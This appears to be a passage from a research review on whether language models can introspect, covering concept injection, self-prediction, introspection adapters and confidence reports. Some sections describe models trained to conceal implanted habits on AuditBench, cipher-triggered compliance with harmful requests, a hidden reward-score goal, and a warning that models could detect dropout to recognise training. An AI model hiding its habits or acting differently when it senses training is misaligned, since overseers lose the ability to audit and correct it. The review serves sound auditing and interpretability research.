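The base OLMo model succeeded at locating injections, even though OLMo could not tell injected trials from ordinary ones until preference optimization. The two results are compatible because the questions were different. A model asked which sentence the researchers disturbed doesn't have to say whether there was a disturbance, so a default answer of "no" can't interfere.

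*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) supports this with disturbances that have no meaning. Dropout sets a random share $p$ of the activations to zero and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$. Gaussian noise adds a small random number to each activation. The researchers disturbed the activations on one of two sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. With a strong enough disturbance, all eight models were right about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%, without any training for the task.

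At moderate strengths, the models still correctly answered more than 95% of questions such as which sentence was about animals, so they weren't simply choosing the disturbed sentence whatever the question. The base model of OLMo 3.1 32B already scored above chance, and every later published stage scored above 95%.

With a single sentence and a yes-or-no question, most models answered yes more often as the disturbance grew, but OLMo rarely answered yes. Fornasiere and colleagues found that preference optimization had made OLMo less likely to answer yes when uncertain, but no less sensitive to the disturbance. This stricter standard of evidence can't fully explain why OLMo became able to detect concepts at that stage, because a stricter standard alone can't help a model that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of trial.

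Most of the models could also learn to tell dropout from noise when the prompt included labelled examples. Few-shot prompting changes no weights, so the information needed to tell them apart must already have been available to the models. Developers sometimes use dropout during training but switch it off afterwards, and Fornasiere and colleagues warn that a model might use the presence of dropout to recognise when it is being trained.

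In Zou and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, untrained models located random vectors less often than they would have by guessing. Zou and colleagues injected a single vector at one token and one layer, whereas Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed every layer throughout a sentence, which probably leaves a clearer trace.

Zou and colleagues also asked why models locate some concepts more reliably than others. The easily located concepts changed the relevant attention heads' inputs only 1.1 to 1.2 times as much as the harder ones, but changed the heads' attention to the right place 1.8 to 5.3 times as much. The difference depended far more on how well the heads were set up to detect the change than on its size. Fine-tuning could plausibly work by improving this detection, but the study covers only models without special training.

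### Accurate reports for the wrong reason

An injection can also produce a correct report without introspection. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* calls this causal bypassing. Injecting a vector for "volcano" makes that word more probable, so the model could correctly complete a trained phrase such as "I detect an injected thought about" just because of that higher probability. This would not meet the requirement in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the model first register the thought internally.

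Training can encourage a related error. According to Rubin and colleagues, Tang and colleagues found in *Interventional training reduces causal bypass in in-context introspection* (2026) that a model's accurate reports on an internal signal can rest on other information correlated with it. For example, if a signal is usually high in angry texts, a model can report it well by judging how angry the text is. If researchers change the signal but not the text, the model can answer correctly only by using the signal itself. Tang and colleagues found that training on such interventions makes models rely less on the correlated information.

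Fonseca Rivera, Rivera and Africa, and Hahami and colleagues all trained their models on interventions, so the models could not have learned to answer from the text. But a model could still name an injected concept, such as "volcano", only because the intervention makes that word more likely.

A stricter test, from the discussion of Morris and Plunkett's post, is to ask about one concept while injecting another. A model making up its answer should tend to say no. Gemma 2 9B did well on a similar test by Rivera and Africa. When the prompt gave the wrong concept, the model named the injected one 89% of the time, although it had been trained on such prompts. When the system prompt described the topic as something else, only 70% of the model's answers were correct.

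The sentence task is less open to this problem because a vector for "volcano" has no connection with the number 4, so it can't make "sentence 4" more likely through its meaning. The model has to use information about where the disturbance occurred, but it may do so in a very limited way. Singh and colleagues objected that a model with a general sensitivity to anomalies would pass some tests of introspection. A model could pass this one just by comparing how unusual its internal activations are for each sentence.

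### Why targeted fine-tuning works

Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary assistant data did not help OLMo detect injections, and more of it made the score slightly worse. The same method works well when the examples contain injections, because using its activations then helps the model fit the examples better.

Suppose that half of the training trials contain an injection and that the text is the same in all of them. A model that ignores the injection can't do better than give "yes" and "no" a probability of one half each, so its average loss on that word is 1 bit. A model that uses the injection can reduce this to almost zero. When the model must choose among ten sentences, the possible reduction is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. Training therefore strongly reinforces a connection between the injection and the answer. Ordinary fine-tuning data contains no injections, so sensitivity to them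 doesn't reduce the loss. From this data, the model learns how an assistant talks about itself, which often means denying that it has internal states.

This also explains why the trials without an injection matter. If every example contained one, the model could reach a low loss by always saying yes. Fine-tuning on answers that affirm internal states had a similar effect in several open models, which began to claim detections whether or not a concept had been injected. This explanation doesn't cover why preference optimization helps without any injections in its data, which remains an open question.

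An incentive isn't enough if the signal is hard to find. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model could gain as much from locating random vectors as concept vectors, but it learned little from the random ones. The signal from concept vectors seems easy to find. Rubin and colleagues' probe needed only 288 labelled trials to locate injections almost perfectly. In Rivera and Africa's experiments, detection on new concepts rose from zero to about 70% in the first of four rounds of training. A model that almost never reported an injected pain state, according to *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, could also learn to name it perfectly.

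Such quick learning is clearly elicitation in the two larger Llama models, which could locate injections perfectly under some conditions before training. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it is closer to acquisition. Before training, that model never did much better than guessing at any layer or strength, so training supplied a link between the trace and the answer that the model did not have in usable form. Having a readable trace isn't enough to count as having the ability, because a network with random weights has one too.

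Fine-tuning an early OLMo checkpoint would show how much pretraining contributes. After 8.4 billion tokens, a probe can already locate the injection, but the model still answers at chance. If that checkpoint learned the task as quickly as the finished model, most of the ability would come from the fine-tuning and from how attention passes information along. Much slower learning would mean that pretraining supplies something beyond the trace the probe detects.

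## Describing one's own behaviour, computations and confidence

People are more likely to ask a model how it would behave in some situation, why it gave an answer, or how sure it is than to ask it to report a concept that a researcher has planted in it. A model can answer all three questions correctly without examining itself, because an outsider who had seen enough of its behaviour could give the same answers. Training a model on facts about itself makes it harder to judge whether it is examining itself, since another model could learn the same facts from the same examples.

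### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, proposed a test for privileged access, meaning information about a model that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. They fine-tune one model on examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on matching examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model then predicts its own behaviour better than the second model predicts it, the first must be using information that the examples don't contain, which would be privileged access.

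The model answers hypothetical questions about its own behaviour. For example, it might have to give the second character of the answer it would write if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions are about whether it would give an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. It must answer without writing out any reasoning first. Each model was trained on 30,000 examples from six sets of prompts and tested on six others.

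| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Before training, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 32.6% of the time, little better than always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in capability alone can't explain the gap. More examples would probably not have closed it, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

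The models also learned things about themselves that were not in their training examples. The examples gave only the most likely answer, but Llama's predictions also came closer to the probabilities of less likely answers. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. Training Llama on itself cut the average error in such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points, compared with 21.3 after cross-training. Binder and colleagues also changed the self-trained GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, it predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

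Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, working out the answer internally and then reading off the property. This would be a case of two-step recall without written steps. The model can do the first step with the same weights that produce its ordinary answers, which another model doesn't have. On this account, privileged access may be little more than having the right weights.

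Self-simulation would also explain why the models couldn't predict the length of their own responses, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. A model can't work out a long answer in the computation that precedes a single token. Self-simulation doesn't as easily explain why Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure such as "Are you sure?" (74.5% accuracy against 76.5%). The training also didn't consistently improve results on most other tests of self-knowledge.

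### Habits and preferences learned from examples

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* that Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples that showed a habit but never named it, then asked the models about it. The habits included preferring gambles to smaller but certain rewards, writing insecure code, and steering a conversation until the other person said a particular word. The models could often describe what they had learned to do, although Betley and colleagues had given them no practice at describing themselves.

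*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) gives two possible explanations for this result. The models may have some access to their own tendencies, or training a model to take risks may also train it to call itself a risk-taker.

Bozoukov and colleagues' experiments make the second reading quite plausible. They reproduced the three habits in open models, using the smallest possible LoRA adapter on a single layer. The model trained to gamble described itself accurately in all of its answers, and the model trained to write insecure code described itself accurately in 85%. Much larger adapters on every layer did about as well (100% and 82%), though they did better in the word game. Adding one fixed vector to the activations in place of the adapter worked equally well.

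Adding a fixed vector resembles injecting the concept of risk, because the vector is the same whatever the question is. It could make both gambles and the word "risk" more probable without the model using any information about its own choices. This is the same problem of causal bypassing that affects tests of injected concepts. The vectors for gambling and for insecure code were nearly perpendicular, and each produced accurate self-descriptions for the other habit only 10–22% of the time, so the training did not create a general capacity for self-description. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites evidence that such reports get worse when the habit appears only after a trigger.

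Plunkett and colleagues asked for something more detailed than a general leaning. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each with one kind of decision. A person called Macbeth, for instance, always chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. The preferred option was the one with the higher score

$$\text{score} = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_5a_5$$

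where $a_1$ to $a_5$ are the option's attributes and $w_1$ to $w_5$ are random weights between −100 and 100. The models saw 50 choices per person but never the weights. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and common sense was no help in guessing them.

The researchers used 5,000 new choices to work out the weights each model actually used, then asked the model in separate conversations how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Versions without the fine-tuning gave reports almost unrelated to those weights. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for 50 of the people and tested them on the other 50. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, so the reports accounted for about 55% of the variation in the weights, up from 25–29%.

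A general leaning towards certain words would not easily produce such specific reports. They still aren't introspective by Binder and colleagues' definition, though, because another model that saw Macbeth's 50 choices could also estimate Macbeth's weights. The same is true of the habits in Betley's study. Plunkett and colleagues' last experiment partly avoids this objection, because the training also improved reports on preferences that the models had before any fine-tuning, which the examples could not have revealed. But those preferences may resemble common human ones, and the study had no cross-trained model to show how well an outsider could guess them. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspect.

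### One adapter for hundreds of implanted habits

A developer who wants to check a fine-tuned model for hidden habits has no correct reports to train it on. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, got round this by training on other models whose habits they knew. They fine-tuned nearly 700 copies of one base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and gave each a different habit. One copy mentioned tidal pools in any context, another played down fire risks, and another introduced errors only when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single LoRA adapter, the introspection adapter, to make every copy state its own habit. The loss for copy $i$ is

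$$-\log p_{M+\Delta_i+A}(y_i \mid x)$$

where $M$ is the base model, $\Delta_i$ is the frozen change that gave the copy its habit, $A$ is the introspection adapter, $x$ is a general question such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and $y_i$ is a correct description. Only $A$ changes during this training. Since all copies share the same $A$ and get the same kinds of question, the adapter can give different answers only by using the effects of $\Delta_i$. A second stage of training used DPO to prefer accurate reports to invented ones.

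The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have a hidden habit, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and were further trained not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its habit. With the adapter, at least one guess was right in 59% of investigations, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals. The lead is modest, and part of the success is due to the investigator. But the adapter had never been trained on models taught to conceal their habits in this way.

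The adapter also worked on models that differed even more from those in its training set. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher, and the adapter helped to expose seven of them at least once, although its output never mentioned the cipher. Another model had 52 habits that all served a hidden goal of getting high scores from a reward model. With the adapter, its answers revealed 16 of these habits, compared with 2 without the adapter, but did not reveal the goal.

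The adapter's reports are often false. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to models without an implanted habit, it tended to describe habits from its own training set. Adding a hundred harmless characters to that training set lowered the rate of correct reports on one group of AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because the adapter had become biased towards reporting harmless habits. An auditor would have to confirm any report by testing the model's behaviour.

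Habits already present in the base model are even harder for the adapter to describe. Shenoy and colleagues measured how often it correctly stated two AuditBench habits. The rates were 22% and 26% when the habits were added by later fine-tuning, but 8% and 10% when they were already in the base model from which all the training copies were made. This would make sense if the adapter mainly learns to describe how a copy differs from its base, since the base has these habits too. The result seriously limits the method's use for developers who want to know what ordinary training has done to a model. Still, the models had never reported these habits when asked directly, so some of the skill carried over.

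Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter elicits a latent ability. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the smallest possible adapter on one layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. A single trained vector raised the rate of accurate reports to 2.4 times the untrained rate. Like the bias vector that helped Gemma to detect injected concepts, this vector can't contain the answer for each model, so the information about the habit must already be in the activations. But most of the performance needed more than a vector, and a model may have information about a habit in its activations without being able to describe the habit. The adapter is easy to apply to a new model, but making it requires hundreds of fine-tuned models and two stages of training.

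### Explaining internal features and the effect of a hint

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe the computations behind their behaviour. The first task was to describe features, represented here as directions in a model's activations. The researchers inserted a feature's vector as if it were an input token and asked the model what activates the feature. If the feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". The training answers came from existing automated methods for labelling features.

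They trained several models to explain Llama 3.1 8B. One test used features they had kept out of training, with a language model grading the descriptions. The other used whole activation vectors from ordinary text, and measured how well a description predicted where similar activations would occur:

| Explainer | Held-out features (out of 100) | Ordinary activations (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|
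| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained (best of five attempts) | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The target model explained itself better than Qwen explained it, and on ordinary activations it also beat a Llama model almost nine times its size. Closely related models did nearly as well, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations. An outside model receives the vector in an unfamiliar format. Training a translation between the two Llama models' activations raised the larger model's scores from 63.9 to 74.1 and from 12.6 to 33.8, so part of the target model's advantage comes from format.

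Familiar activations also made learning faster. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final score on held-out features, whereas Qwen reached only 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's. The last row of the table suggests that training helped more on held-out features, where it nearly doubled the score, than on ordinary activations, where it added only about six points. The untrained model could already describe ordinary activations fairly well when only the best of several attempts was counted.

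In a second pair of tasks, Qwen3 8B had to predict the effects of interventions on itself. In one, the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from another sentence. After training, Qwen predicted the exact outcome 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a Llama model trained on the same task and 5.0% for untrained Qwen. In the other, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to an MMLU question and asked how the answer would change without it. Trained Qwen was right 83.4% of the time, Llama 58.1% and untrained Qwen 8.9%.

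The result on hints is better evidence of privileged access, because both models saw only text and neither had to interpret an unfamiliar vector. However, the untrained model may not have lacked the ability. It predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6% of cases, when it changed in about half, but a strong default answer may hide some of what a model could report, as with injected concepts.

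### Explanations that follow changed behaviour

In Li and colleagues' method, the training answers describe the model as it was before training, but training changes the model. Suppose a model originally answers A with a hint and B without it, so its training answer is "the response would change to B". If the trained model answers B either way, the correct explanation is now "the response would not change". A model that had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour would still give the old explanation.

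Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that models can learn to give the new one. They trained Qwen3 8B with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{explain}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \parallel p)$$

where the first term rewards the old explanations, and the second penalises the model when its answer probabilities $p$ move away from the original ones, $p_0$. The penalty reduced the change in behaviour without eliminating it. The researchers then looked at the cases where the old and new explanations differed. The model sided with its current behaviour in 79% of cases about hints, 82% of cases about flattering the user in moral judgements, and 63% of cases about refusing requests. Without the penalty, the old explanations fitted better.

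One likely reason is that a single rule, "work out what I would answer and report it", fits most of the training examples as long as behaviour stays close to them. A model that follows this rule automatically gives up-to-date explanations. In support of this, when the researchers copied activations from one question to another, the copies that changed the model's answer also tended to change its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

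The examples do not have to be very accurate. When Guo and colleagues continually rewrote them so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour, the model's explanations followed its behaviour at 70% agreement or more, but not at 60%. The effect persisted when all the explanations came from a Llama model that agreed with Qwen on only 53% of examples, although accuracy fell from 88% to 69%, so the 70% threshold can't be a general rule. Random errors may do more harm than the systematic differences between two models. Guo and colleagues also varied the learning rate and report evidence that agreement is not the only factor.

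The model could also explain behaviour it had learned separately. Guo and colleagues trained it to answer nonsense questions about imaginary things, while teaching it to explain its answers only on questions about real things. It correctly explained 90.5% of its answers to the nonsense questions it had trained on. A version that had never seen those questions could predict its answers only at chance. Developers might therefore be able to train a model to explain itself once and have its explanations stay accurate after later training. But Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue, so they don't know whether broader training would work the same way.

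### A test in which outsiders do as well

Planted hints are unusually simple causes because the researcher knows in advance what to remove and what to look for. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected causes from real conversations. An AI investigator looked for unexpected behaviour and ran experiments to find its cause. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30.

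Each experiment shows whether a given edit to the prompt changes the model's behaviour, which provides a question with a known answer. Training Qwen3 8B on tens of thousands of these questions helped a lot. Before training, it answered "yes" to nearly every question. Afterwards, on a test it had not trained for, it recognised 82% of the cases in which a user's opinion had changed its verdict, and wrongly said "yes" in 9% of the others.

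Karvonen and colleagues then applied the cross-training test in both directions to Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 24,000 examples for each. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either model and saw only the conversation, did about as well. Training did improve the models' predictions, but apparently by teaching them how such a model tends to behave, which an outsider can also learn.

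This conflicts with the result of Li and colleagues, who found a 25-point advantage with the same pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Privileged access may be fragile, since Binder's models also had no advantage in predicting whether pressure would change their answers. Or a model may have to learn what it generally does before it can benefit from any private information, which would take more examples when the questions are varied. If models rely on self-simulation, answer length could also explain the conflict. In Li's test the model could work out a one-letter answer internally, but most answers in real conversations are too long for that. Neither study tested this by varying the length of the answers.

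Their study is also relevant to introspection adapters. Three tools that read activations had helped investigators find implanted habits, but none helped Opus 4.8 predict the effects of edits in real conversations. Narrow fine-tuning tends to leave conspicuous traces, such as an active concept that the prompt doesn't mention. Ordinary behaviour depends on how a model responds to something in the prompt, and the tools' outputs almost never described that relationship. Success with implanted habits may therefore be weak evidence that a tool would work on habits that arise from ordinary training.

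### Reports of confidence

Confidence is a more promising subject for self-report, because a model's uncertainty is partly visible in the probabilities it gives to possible answers. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* tests whether training strengthens Llama 3.1 8B's existing sensitivity to its own uncertainty. It compares the model's stated confidence with the uncertainty in its answer probabilities when it only answers the question. The two were related more closely than chance even in the pretrained model. The relationship was stronger after instruction tuning and stronger still after fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter.

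The same study used the Delegate Game, in which a model chooses between answering a question and passing it to someone else. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes the game as a way to discourage models from judging questions by superficial signs of difficulty. Fine-tuning Llama on these decisions also improved its stated confidence, although the training examples contained no confidence ratings. If the training had taught only a habit of wording, the improvement would not have carried over from decisions to numerical ratings. Changing the relevant directions in the model's activations altered its confidence reports but left its accuracy largely intact, so the reports depend on an internal signal. Together, these results favour the view that training elicited an ability the model already had.

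A sense of uncertainty is still different from knowing whether one is right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. They compared the predictions with accuracy, meaning the probability that the model gives to the right option, and with consistency:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

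Here $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. A model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others has an accuracy of 0.01 and a consistency of 0.88. If it based its confidence on its consistency, it would be very confident in this wrong answer.

Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics kept out of the training set. Part of the increase may come from a change in how confidence was measured, because the researchers asked the models to state a number before training, but afterwards read it from the activations with a trained formula.

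The trained models' confidence matched their accuracy almost perfectly on arithmetic questions similar to those in training. On medical and general science questions from new topics, it matched the consistency of a model's answers more closely than their accuracy, and it was far too high when a model reliably chose the same wrong option. The models learned to track consistency early in training and did so on other subjects too, but they learned to track accuracy later and only on questions similar to those in training.

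Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to a first-person view and accuracy tracking to a third-person view, since an observer could also learn which topics a model is good at. The part of the skill that generalises is therefore probably the part that relies on the model's internal state. That state doesn't show whether a firmly held belief is true, so no amount of practice at reading it would reveal a false one. After training, the adapted models could no longer answer the questions and could only estimate confidence.

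A model may also fail to use its uncertainty sensibly. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted expressions of confidence or doubt into the reasoning of open models as they decided whether to delegate a problem. Delegation rates differed by a median of 20.6 percentage points between the two. But only 42% of the changed decisions fell on the right problems, 2 points more than random selection would give. The models acted on the inserted words regardless of what they could actually do.

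### What scale contributes after training

Larger models gain more from being trained to describe their learned habits, but without that training they do little better than smaller ones. Shenoy and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters. Without an introspection adapter, all three described their implanted habits correctly less than 10% of the time. With one, accuracy on held-out habits rose from 37.7% in the smallest model to 77.3% in the largest. The larger models may also have learned the habits more thoroughly, which would have given them more to describe.

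Binder and colleagues found a similar difference that is much more clearly connected to privileged access. Training improved GPT-3.5's predictions of its own behaviour, but its advantage over a cross-trained model was only 0.8 points, compared with 13 to 17 points for GPT-4o and Llama 70B. They suspect that GPT-3.5 is too weak to work out both its answer and a property of that answer in a single pass. If so, scale matters because it improves reasoning without written steps, and a small model could contain a lot of information about itself that it can't use.

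Variety in the training data can matter as much as size. When Shenoy and colleagues raised the number of habit categories from one to seven for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on held-out habits of the same general kinds rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. Accuracy on the less familiar AuditBench models rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories, then stopped improving. The larger Llama model did better on AuditBench, which is one reason they consider scale the most important of their changes to an earlier method.

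Scale doesn't remove a bad default answer, though. Karvonen and colleagues also trained a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on experiments about itself. It became better at ranking edits by how likely they were to change its behaviour, but it still rarely answered "yes". When a user's opinion had changed its verdict, it reported this in 11% of cases, compared with 82% for the trained 8-billion-parameter model. Much of what it had learned showed only in the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", so a user reading its answers would have missed it.
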